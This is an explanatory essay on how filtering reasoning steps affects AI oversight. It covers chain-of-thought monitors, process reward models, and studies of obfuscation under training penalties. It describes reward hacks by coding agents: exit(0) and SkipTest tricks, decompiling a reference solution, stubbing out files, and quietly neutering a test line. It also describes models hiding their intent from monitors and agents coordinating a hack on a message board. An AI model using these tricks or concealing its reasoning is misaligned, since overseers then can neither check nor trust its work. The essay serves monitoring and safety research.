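# Does Filtering Out Bad Reasoning Steps Hide Evidence That AI Overseers Need?

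## Reasoning traces, filters and the evidence overseers use

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called its *chain of thought*, before it gives an answer. Given a hard equation, it may write several pages, trying a substitution that fails and starting again, before it gives a four-line solution. Overseers can search those pages for misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can work far better than checking actions and answers alone.

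Developers also have reasons to remove much of this text, which contains mistakes, false starts and occasionally a plan to cheat. They filter such steps out while the model works, while they train it, and when they show or store the result. Whether this removes evidence that overseers need depends a good deal on the stage at which they filter.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as written text, which the model reads before it produces the next token. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) infer that any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, at some point, so the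 text acts as working memory. People can usually read this text because the model learned to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues also warn that some of the relevant reasoning may stay out of the text, and that easy tasks may need no written steps.

Models learn to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, through *reinforcement learning*, which scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Under *outcome supervision*, the score depends only on the final answer or result, so the chain of thought can contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave.

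An *agent* is a model that also takes actions, such as running programs or editing files. Its *reasoning trace* records its chain of thought, its tool calls and their results as it works on a task. A *raw trace* is one that has not been summarised, cut or rewritten. A *clean transcript* is one from which a person or a program has removed errors, abandoned attempts or unwanted thoughts.

### Who reads the trace

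*Loss of Oversight* divides overseers' work into auditing a model before release, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues wrote the May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

A *monitor*, usually another model but sometimes a person, reads traces to detect errors or misbehaviour. It can block an action or pass it to a human for review. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring system: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

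An auditor has more time and wants to know how the model will behave once people rely on it. A good test result can be misleading because the model may have memorised the answer, or recognised that it was being tested and adjusted its behaviour. Korbak and colleagues note that reading the trace can reveal either problem.

Of all overseers, investigators need the most evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days in total at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, according to noze's *The METR investigation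 into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The trade publication The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to have complete transcripts too.

These readers all need *monitorability*, which is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a model is doing and why. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons faithfully in French while its monitor knows no French. They distinguish monitorability from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer. In their view, an overseer doesn't need full faithfulness as long as the text allows a correct judgment on the question at hand, such as whether an agent tampered with a test.

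### Errors, hesitation and stated misbehaviour

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a program that counts the days between two dates. One test fails, and the agent has to make it pass. The agent's trace has six steps.

1. The agent runs the test. From 28 February to 1 March 2024 the program should count two days, and it counts one.
2. The agent writes that the counting loop must stop a day early, and that adding one to the total will fix it.
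3. It writes that this may be wrong, because the tests for other months pass and adding one would break them.
4. It writes that it could have the program return 2 whenever it receives exactly these two dates, and the test would pass.
5. It opens the leap-year function, finds that the function recognises only years divisible by 400, and corrects the rule.
6. It runs all the tests, which pass, and reports that it has fixed the leap-year rule.

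Step 2 is an *error*, but the agent caught it, so it did no harm to the finished program. An auditor can still learn from it about the mistakes this model tends to make. If the error had reached the finished program, an investigator would want to find the line where it began.

Step 3 is *hesitation*, which includes doubt, backtracking and discarded attempts. It is relevant to how much to trust the result. Someone who reads only the final report won't know that the agent almost changed a working loop.

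Step 4 begins *stated misbehaviour*, text in which a model sets out something its developer or user would forbid. Special-casing a test is a common form of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Traces can state this bluntly, and Korbak and colleagues quote phrases such as "Let's hack". In the example, though, the agent drops the idea, so Step 4 is only weak evidence of misbehaviour in this run. It is better evidence that the model can come up with the trick and might use it on a harder bug. A careful human programmer might also jot down a bad option to reject it, so a monitor that flags every such line as misbehaviour will raise false alarms.

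Reasoning traces can differ greatly even when the model does the same thing. Guan and colleagues gave models impossible coding tasks, so a model could pass the tests only by subverting them. In one trace, the model considered altering the code as it ran and wrote that this was "arguably cheating". In another, it hacked the tests without mentioning it and told the user that it had implemented the fix.

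Steps 2, 3 and 4 also involve no tool calls, so a monitor that sees only actions gets steps 1, 5 and 6, the same steps a clean transcript would contain. When Guan and colleagues compared monitors, those that read only the chain of thought did significantly better than those that read only tool calls and final answers, and monitors with access to everything generally did best.

### Where developers filter

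The earliest point at which filtering can happen is *search during generation*. The system samples several possible next steps, has a checker score them, and continues from the best, instead of letting the model write one chain of thought from start to finish. *Pruning* means abandoning a line of reasoning because the checker gives it a poor score. The checker is often a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each reasoning step, usually by the probability that it is correct. The user gets the answer at the end of the surviving path.

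*Rewards in training* act on the model itself. *Process supervision* means training or selecting a model by judging each reasoning step, whereas outcome supervision judges only the result. A developer might reward valid steps, brevity or the absence of offensive content. Korbak and colleagues think some process supervision could plausibly make models reason more safely, but they expect it could also make the text a less faithful guide to how a model reaches its decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal, but allows that research may yet favour process supervision even if it reduces monitorability. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its frontier models, and restates this in *Reasoning models struggle to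 control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

*Selection of training data* can have a similar effect without any penalty. A developer has a model generate many traces, filters out bad traces or passages, and trains a model to imitate what remains. The new model learns from examples in which steps like 2, 3 and 4 hardly occur. Model-generated training data can also increase a model's control over its own chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

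*Display or storage* comes last. Many products show the user a summary in place of the chain of thought, and a company may also keep only a shortened record. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wanted the internal text rather than the summary, so they could study only models whose internal traces they could get. Evidence can also be lost unintentionally. In long coding sessions, an agent runs out of room for its own history and replaces the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction. When OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model, it acknowledged that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed. The agent itself had been working from this shortened record, and OpenAI introduced notes that the agent keeps across the session as a remedy.

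### Deleting a record and changing its writer

The table applies each filter to the six-step trace, on the assumption that the filter catches steps 2, 3 and 4.

| Filter | What the filtered record contains | Where the missing steps may survive | What the model writes on the next such task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search during generation | Steps 1, 5 and 6 | Steps 2 and 4 in the search log, if the developer keeps one; step 3 nowhere | The same kinds of step as before |
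| Rewards in training | All six steps, each with a score | Nothing is missing yet | Fewer steps like 2, 3 and 4 |
| Selection of training data | Steps 1, 5 and 6, or no trace at all | The archive of rejected material, if there is one | Text closer to the selected examples |
| Display or storage | A summary of steps 5 and 6 | The company's servers, if it keeps the raw trace | The same kinds of step as before |

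Step 3 does not appear under search because the checker drops the wrong diagnosis before the agent can question it. Step 4 might get through, because a checker that rates steps by whether they lead to a passing test has no basis for marking down special-casing.

The last column matters most. Search and display filters delete or hide a record of what the model did, but they don't change the model, so a developer can keep the evidence by saving the search log or the raw trace. Training filters change the model so that it never writes the record, which leaves the developer nothing to save.

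Suppose that after such training the agent's traces contain nothing like step 4. The agent may have stopped special-casing, or it may still be doing it without mentioning it. The second case is *obfuscation*, a change caused by training in which the chain of thought stops showing misbehaviour that continues. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent while most of the misbehaviour continued. Somebody would have to look at the code to find out whether the agent still special-cases, because the chain of thought alone cannot settle it.

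A clean transcript may give a monitor no sign that something is missing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes text that lacks the relevant information from text that is illegible and from clear text that the monitor misjudges. Deleted steps and unwritten steps both count as missing information and look the same to the reader. Some completeness checks would also pass transcripts with such steps missing. Emmons and colleagues score a chain of thought on whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the final answer, and they deliberately don't penalize wrong turns. Steps 1, 5 and 6 would probably get full marks.

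In practice, the types of filter overlap. When a developer trains the next model on the paths that survived a search, the filter no longer just deletes reasoning but also changes the model that writes it. A display filter can instead help protect the model from such changes. Korbak and colleagues fear that showing users the chain of thought would create pressure to train it to "look safe", and the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publication for much the same reason. Hiding the raw text from the public may therefore help keep it informative for overseers, provided they can still read it.

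Evidence can also go missing without a filter. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI told Axios that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). In December, drawing on AISI's tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

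### Four positions

Some researchers and developers favour filtering out bad steps, in both search and training, because it makes answers more reliable and perhaps makes reasoning safer. Others object specifically to penalising bad steps in training, since a model may learn to keep misbehaving without mentioning it in the trace. Some think developers may clean what the user sees as long as they keep the raw trace for monitors, auditors and investigators. Sceptics respond that traces are weak evidence with or without filters, and that overseers should rely more on what models do and on what happens inside them.

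These camps disagree on three questions. The first is what discarded steps reveal, since an overseer loses little when abandoned branches are pruned if those branches are mostly noise. The second is how much training pressure changes what a model writes, and whether light pressure does the same damage as heavy pressure. The third is what investigators have learned from raw traces that they could not have learned from a clean transcript or a log of actions.

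## The case for filtering out bad steps

Supporters of filtering point out that a model can reach a right answer through wrong steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example, chosen for its bad reasoning, from a model trained only on final answers. The problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. A check on answers alone would accept this solution because 12 is correct.

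Some tasks have no short answer to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, make this point about mathematical proofs, where the reader wants the derivation itself. They report that models trained on final answers still frequently write invalid proofs and often accept faulty ones as valid. Checking each step is the obvious remedy. Supporters also argue that rewarding sound steps helps safety, because the model will learn to reason in ways that people endorse.

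### How developers build a step checker

A process reward model is trained on labelled steps. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Every step before the marked one was labelled "correct", and the rest were labelled "incorrect". The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous. That left 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

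They then trained a language model to predict the label after each step. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) writes out the quantity that such training minimises:

loss = −Σ log p(true label | problem, steps so far)

If the annotators labelled a step correct, it adds about 0.11 to the loss when the checker gave "correct" a probability of 0.90, and about 0.92 when the checker gave it 0.40. After training, the probability of "correct" is the step's score. The checker in that paper, which judges reasoning about software tests, agreed with human-verified labels on 77% of steps. If its errors were independent, it would judge every step correctly in only about 7% of ten-step traces.

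Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate them automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method. A second model completes the solution N times from the step in question, and the step's label is the fraction of completions that reach the known answer:

label of a step = completions that reach the known answer / N

This measures whether success is still possible after a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is right. For example, the second step of the agent repairing the day-counting program is a wrong diagnosis. If another model continues from there ten times, and in seven of them corrects the mistake and gets the test to pass, the wrong diagnosis gets a label of 0.7. A completion that special-cases the test also counts as a success.

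Test results show this weakness. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tested checkers on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked where the reasoning goes wrong. With labels of this kind, the average F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 27.7 out of 100. Scores were consistently higher with labels based on how far a step moves the model towards the known answer.

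### From step scores to a chosen answer

Suppose a model writes two three-step solutions to the same problem, and the checker scores each step. To compare them, the developer has to combine each solution's three scores into one. The developer can multiply the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. The developer can also take the lowest score, which treats a solution as only as good as its worst step.

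| Solution | Step scores | Product after two steps | Final product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.855 | 0.342 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 | 0.810 | 0.689 | 0.85 |

*Best-of-N selection* generates N complete solutions and returns the one with the highest score. Here N is two, and B wins under either rule. Uesato and colleagues used 96 solutions per problem, so the user of such a system would not see 95 of them.

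*Beam search* makes its choices earlier. It scores partial solutions, keeps the best few, extends those and scores again. A beam that kept only one solution would drop B after the second step, when its score is 0.810 against 0.855, and would never generate B's strong third step. A beam of two would keep both. When Uesato and colleagues chose after every step instead of among finished solutions, final-answer errors rose modestly, by one or two percentage points.

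*Tree search* can return to a branch it left. In the best-known version, Monte Carlo tree search, the system stores partial solutions as a tree. Each round follows a promising branch, adds a step, estimates how likely that step is to lead to a solution, and updates the estimates for the steps before it. Branches with few visits get a bonus, so the search might go back to B after A's third step scored 0.40. Developers also use tree search to produce step labels, and *MM-PRM* (2025) calls it the most effective way to produce them at scale.

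How a developer combines the scores also determines whether a solution with a corrected mistake survives. If a model makes one bad step, scored 0.10, then notices and repairs it, and every other step scores 0.95, the solution scores 0.10 under the minimum rule and even less under the product rule. It will probably lose to a solution that never went wrong. But some checkers estimate the chance of eventual success, so it is natural to use their score for the last step, which here is 0.95. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) describe two public checkers, Skywork, whose last score counts, and Qwen, whose lowest score counts.

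Multiplying the step scores also favours short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to about 0.60, while three steps at 0.85 multiply to about 0.61. A model that double-checks its work adds steps, and every added step with a score below 1 lowers the product. So a filter meant to remove errors can also remove hesitation, even if the checker finds nothing wrong with it.

### What the early experiments found

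Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and reasoning error, the share of *correctly answered* problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters judged reasoning error on 200 solutions per method.

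| Training of the model | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then rewards from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
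| Human solutions, then rewards from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows illustrate the supporters' point well. The two models were wrong about equally often, but the one trained only on answers had far more bad reasoning behind its right answers. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed this difference.

In the last two rows, the outcome reward model did as well as the process reward model, even though it is trained only on whether a whole solution reached the right answer and nobody has to label its steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics,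 where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. The small differences in reasoning error mean little, because the 3.4% figure could be anything from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to see a mistake.

A system can also use step scores to decide when not to answer. The fourth system in the table cut its final-answer error from 14.1% to 2.7% by declining to answer the 30% of problems on which the checker was least confident. Systems whose models had learned from human solutions gained more from this than the one trained on final answers, perhaps because the checker could rely more on their steps.

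*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, May 2023) moved to MATH, a harder set of problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps, and labelling worked better when the researchers chose which solutions to send to the labellers instead of picking at random. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the main test. The team generated many solutions to each problem, used a process reward model and an outcome reward model to select one solution each, and counted how often the selected solution had the right answer. The process-supervised system solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. It beat outcome supervision regardless of how many solutions were generated per problem, and its lead widened as that number grew.

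That widening is good evidence for the method. More candidates raise the chance of finding a correct solution, but also of finding a wrong one that the checker happens to score highly. The process reward model evidently gave wrong solutions high scores less often.

### The safety argument

OpenAI's announcement claims that process supervision has a safety benefit because it judges each step separately and so "directly rewards the model for following an aligned chain-of-thought". OpenAI also expects the reasoning to be easier to interpret, because the model learns to follow a process that people have approved. Outcome supervision, by contrast, may reward an unaligned process, and it is generally harder to scrutinise.

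In the announcement, OpenAI also argued that safer methods sometimes make a system perform worse, a loss known as an *alignment tax*, and that developers under commercial pressure may reject such methods. In mathematics, process supervision also improved the answers, so OpenAI described its alignment tax as negative and hoped that this would encourage adoption. It said that nobody knew how far the results would apply to other domains.

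Uesato and colleagues make a different argument, about *tampering*, which means corrupting the source of one's own feedback. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to maximise its users' overall satisfaction. The assistant might nudge users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, and so get higher ratings later. If users instead judge each action on its own merits when it happens, the assistant can still influence them, but a later change in their preferences doesn't raise the reward for the earlier action. Training therefore creates no incentive for this manipulation.

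The tampering argument works if a person judges the action itself, but it fails if the step's label is the fraction of continuations that end well, because an action that manipulates the user or fools the test then earns credit for its consequences. Automatic labels of this sort are common for agents, so the safety case is weakest in the setting where tampering matters most. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so developers estimate correctness from the eventual outcome.

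OpenAI's evidence also doesn't fully support its safety claim, because the published comparison is about picking among finished solutions, while the claim is about what a model learns when developers reward its steps. A checker can be excellent at picking solutions without making it safe to reward steps. Uesato and colleagues themselves caution, especially for cases where deception is possible, that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning, most of which happens inside the network. OpenAI's current policy is to put no direct training pressure on its frontier models' chains of thought, which is hard to reconcile with its 2023 argument, at least for those models.

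### Step checking since DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model whose training relied little on step checking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early version, R1-Zero, which was rewarded under fixed rules for getting the right answer and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. During training, its accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to re-examine its work and try alternatives, although neither habit was directly rewarded.

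DeepSeek tried process reward models and lists three difficulties. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, using a learned checker "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the checker to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the rest of training.

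DeepSeek also got disappointing results from tree search. Text has far more possible continuations than chess has moves, and their number grows exponentially as the text gets longer. When the researchers capped how far each branch could extend, the search tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not the best available. The search also relied on a second model to estimate the value of each partial solution, and the researchers found it hard to train that model to give fine-grained estimates.

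This rejection is limited. DeepSeek says its failures don't show the methods can't work, and it grants that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search. It also filtered the reasoning text in other ways. It rewarded the final R1 model for keeping its chain of thought in one language, which slightly reduced performance, and used a safety reward model that judged the whole response, including the reasoning.

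Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make the checker better at reasoning. *Recycling Failures* (2026) traces the shift from models that output only a score to *generative* verifiers such as GenPRM and ThinkPRM, which write out an argument before giving a verdict. *PRO-Step* (2026) extends the idea to systems that look up documents as they work. Its checker assesses whether a step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports that other groups train step checkers with formal verification tools instead of human annotators. The paper itself proposes using rules instead of a learned judge where possible, checking each operation against its declared input and output types.

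Tree search has also returned to training. *DeepSearch* (2025) built it into the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters and reported gains on mathematics benchmarks. That model is far smaller than R1, so the result doesn't show whether DeepSeek's scaling problems have been solved.

This work has gone furthest in proof checking. Shao and colleagues, also at DeepSeek, had experts score model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound overall with minor errors, and 0 for fatally flawed. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the score. The first version could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while inventing the faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the alleged faults existed and justified the score. With this *meta-verification*, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose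 from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself did the rating.

For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds to address the faults found. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These results answer part of DeepSeek's earlier scepticism, but the verifier grades complete proofs, so there is no need to determine where one step ends and the next begins.

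Generative verifiers have a side benefit for overseers because they produce written explanations of why a line of reasoning was rejected. A bare score of 0.40 in a search log shows little more than that the system abandoned it. If the developer keeps the written objections, and something like meta-verification has made them trustworthy, an auditor can learn more from the filtered-out material than from ordinary failed attempts.

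### Sound steps in a bad plan

A checker that looks for errors may not flag misconduct. In the day-counting example, the agent writes that special-casing the two dates would make the test pass, which is true. An annotator who follows the rule of Uesato and colleagues would not mark this step, because it contains no mistake and the agent can still reach a proper fix without undoing anything.

Uesato and colleagues see mathematics as a favourable case because a wrong step there usually spoils the answer, so training for right answers also encourages good steps. In other domains, bad behaviour may raise the score, as when manipulating people raises the satisfaction they report. When discussing how hard tampering is to detect, they also note that harmless-looking decisions can combine to have large effects. A judge who approves steps one at a time could approve every step of a plan made up of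 such decisions.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a process reward model is given the problem and all the steps so far, so it can take the direction of the plan into account and score more than factual correctness. *PRO-Step* already scores two properties, and a developer could add a third, such as whether the user would accept the step. This seems sensible for search, since the developer can still save the rejected branch. In training, the objection to penalising bad thoughts applies, because the agent can avoid the penalty by not writing the proposal down.

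### Checkers that models can fool

Learned checkers have systematic flaws, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models optimised directly on step scores can exploit them without reasoning any better. Tiwari and colleagues tested how serious this problem is, first by making small changes to mathematical solutions. Rewording hardly affected the scores, as one would hope. But when they paired a solution with an unrelated problem, the Qwen checker usually still gave it high scores.

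They then searched for text that would raise the score of a flawed solution. Adding a hundred tokens raised the smallest Skywork checker's average score from 0.24 to 0.95, and the effective strings were largely formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". A larger Skywork checker was much more resistant. The Qwen checker's scores fell, apparently because it scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, and text that raises one step's score can lower another's.

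That resistance did not carry over to reinforcement learning. When the checker's score was the only reward, small models reached scores above 0.9 on competition problems while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. Models trained against the Skywork checker wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, while those trained against the Qwen checker avoided errors by writing very little of substance. Writing so little may be worse for an overseer, since it leaves hardly anything in the trace to examine.

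These models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained with no reward for correct answers, a setup few developers would choose in practice. A common safeguard is to combine rewards for reasoning and correctness. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method called Posterior GRPO, which adds a reward for good reasoning only when the final program is correct. This safeguard is only as reliable as the test of correctness. An agent that special-cases the test can pass it and also collect the reward for well-written reasoning.

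A more cautious reply is to use checkers for selection but not for training, which is close to what DeepSeek recommended to save computation. Selection still favours candidates that the checker overrates, and more strongly when there are more candidates. But the model doesn't learn from the selection, so it can't get steadily better at fooling the checker.

### Learning with the mistakes left in

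Filtering training data has a different drawback. A model that sees only clean solutions may never learn what to do after a mistake. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded the programs' 500,000 attempts at puzzles with four input numbers. The records included dead ends and backtracking, and only about 57% of the attempts ended in a solution.

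They trained one model with 250 million parameters on these messy records and an identical one on the shortest correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems. The second model therefore saw 500,000 correct solutions, while the first saw 285,000. On problems with new combinations of numbers, the model trained on the messy records solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on clean solutions. After further training that rewarded correctness, the models that had learned to search also solved 36% of the problems that the original search programs had failed to solve.

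Supporters of clean data can object that the comparison was unfair, because the model trained on mistakes and recoveries could try many possibilities within one long response, while the model trained on clean solutions had a single attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage by giving both kinds of model the same amount of computing power and letting the clean model use its share on many separate attempts. They also trained the clean model only on the 285,000 problems that the search had solved. The clean model now did consistently better on Countdown, but the model trained on mistakes and recoveries did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which need much deeper search.

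A plausible explanation for the Countdown result is that the model trained on search records copied the habits of the program that produced them, including the inefficient ones, while the clean model found better strategies of its own. Qin and colleagues also trained a version on records that skipped one intermediate step of the search. It did about as well as the clean model, which suggests that it had learned to do the missing step internally. This is more efficient, but an overseer could no longer read that step in the text.

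Reinforcement learning changed the comparison again. The model that could backtrack then solved nearly 70% of the Countdown test problems, compared with 57% for its teacher program. The clean model got much better at its first attempt, solving a little over 40%, but its attempts became so alike that extra ones stopped helping. This is probably the more relevant result, since developers now train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning, although the models here had only 17 million parameters and played one game. The clean model's earlier win also relied on anyone being able to check a Countdown solution instantly, so that one success among many attempts is enough. With a real software bug, a developer may not be able to tell which attempt succeeded.

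So the evidence doesn't always favour clean data, and supporters of filtering needn't claim that it does. They can better reply that a checker can find mistakes without removing them. *Recycling Failures* uses a process reward model to find the wrong steps in failed attempts and build training signals from them. *DeepSearch* deliberately trains on wrong solutions, and did best when it picked the one the model had been most confident in.

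Shao and colleagues go further and reward the model for admitting its errors. Their proof-writing model must follow each proof with an assessment of it. The proof's score makes up 0.76 of the reward, and the accuracy and justification of the assessment make up 0.24. A model that submits a proof worth 0.5 and calls it perfect earns at most 0.50 in total. If it gives the same proof an honest and well-argued 0.5, it earns 0.62. The model earns the most by finding and fixing the faults before submitting, but if it can't, it still earns more by admitting them than by claiming the proof is perfect.

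This form of step checking is the most attractive for an overseer because it rewards the model for adding evidence to the record. It works because the verifier can find a gap in a proof whether or not the model reports it. A developer who wanted to reward a coding agent for reporting that it had considered rigging a test would need a way to detect that thought when the agent left it out.

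## The case against penalising bad steps in training

Without a way to detect the thoughts a model leaves out, a developer can penalise only the ones it writes down. In March 2025 Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tried this on a coding agent at OpenAI and reported the results in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The agent cheated somewhat less, but its chain of thought almost stopped revealing the cheating that remained. Four months later Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, cited this result when they called monitorability fragile. They argue that a written intention to misbehave is often the clearest sign of misbehaviour. If so, a penalty may remove the sign more easily than the behaviour.

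### Reading a model's reasoning during training

Baker and colleagues began by monitoring a reasoning model, at the time OpenAI's most advanced model, while the company trained it. Each task gave the model a partly written code repository and a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as intended. The model earned its reward by making all the tests pass. The researchers used a second model, GPT-4o, as the monitor and prompted it to judge whether the first had edited or skipped the tests, hardcoded part of the program, or otherwise passed without doing the work.

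Two hacks spread to nearly every training task. In one, the model called `exit(0)`, exploiting a bug that let it leave the program before all the tests had run. In the other, it raised a `SkipTest` exception from ordinary code, so the testing software skipped the check. A simple text search can find both hacks once somebody knows what to look for, so the researchers could check the monitors' flags against the search results. The table gives each monitor's *recall*, the share of these hacks that it flagged, and its *precision*, the share of its flags that the text search confirmed.

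| Monitor | What it read | Recall, `exit(0)` | Recall, `SkipTest` | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

Access to the chain of thought raised GPT-4o's recall from 60% to 95% with little loss of precision. The precision figures are probably too low, because the monitors also flagged real hacks that the text search did not cover.

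GPT-4o was much weaker at programming than the model it monitored. This is encouraging for oversight, since people will increasingly have to rely on weaker models to check stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini, which is weaker still, did badly, but it often failed to return any verdict, so it may have struggled with long prompts rather than with recognising hacks.

The monitor also caught hacks that worked on only one task. In one case, the model found a compiled reference solution left in the task by mistake, decompiled it and copied the code. In another, the data library pandas produced an error, so the model wrote a fake local version and deleted or stubbed out 19 other files until the tests passed. The monitor flagged the `SkipTest` hack before the human team noticed it. Once the team fixed the bugs that allowed the two widespread hacks, both quickly declined.

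The 95% figure covers only two hacks with an obvious signature. The researchers found few hacks that the monitor missed, but they did not search systematically. They also say that such monitors work less well against simple tricks that a model can use without deliberate reasoning, like special formatting that fools a reward model.

### Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward

If a monitor can find bad thoughts, a developer might try to train them away. To test this, Baker and colleagues needed a measure of cheating that did not depend on the monitor. They made it possible for a less advanced model to edit the unit tests and the testing software, but instructed it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if every test passed with the model's changes in place, but at least one failed when they undid its changes to the tests.

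OpenAI researchers first rewarded a model only for passing the tests, and its rate of cheating rose steadily. By halfway through training, the monitor, GPT-4o, was catching almost all of the cheating, though in this experiment it read only the chain of thought. The monitor caught more because the model had become more open about what it was doing, not because the monitor had improved. In one published example, the model writes that it can skip all the tests by adding a function that always skips, and then adds the function.

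In the second run, the model was rewarded only if the tests passed and GPT-4o, the monitor, flagged nothing. Throughout training, this penalised model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised model from the first run. It cheated no more than that model at first, and less over training as a whole. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero.

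OpenAI also published a trace from the penalised model. It contains a long discussion of why a counter in the program increases too early, including a plausible cause. The model then replaces the line of the test that checks the counter with a command that does nothing. The only hint of this change in the reasoning is the last line, which mentions a "test adapted to behavior" as an alternative to fixing the program.

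Anyone who looked at that edit would have spotted the cheat. The monitor missed it because the researchers hid the model's actions from it to study the chain of thought in isolation. So the fall in recall measures how much evidence the chain of thought lost, and a monitor that also read the actions would have caught more.

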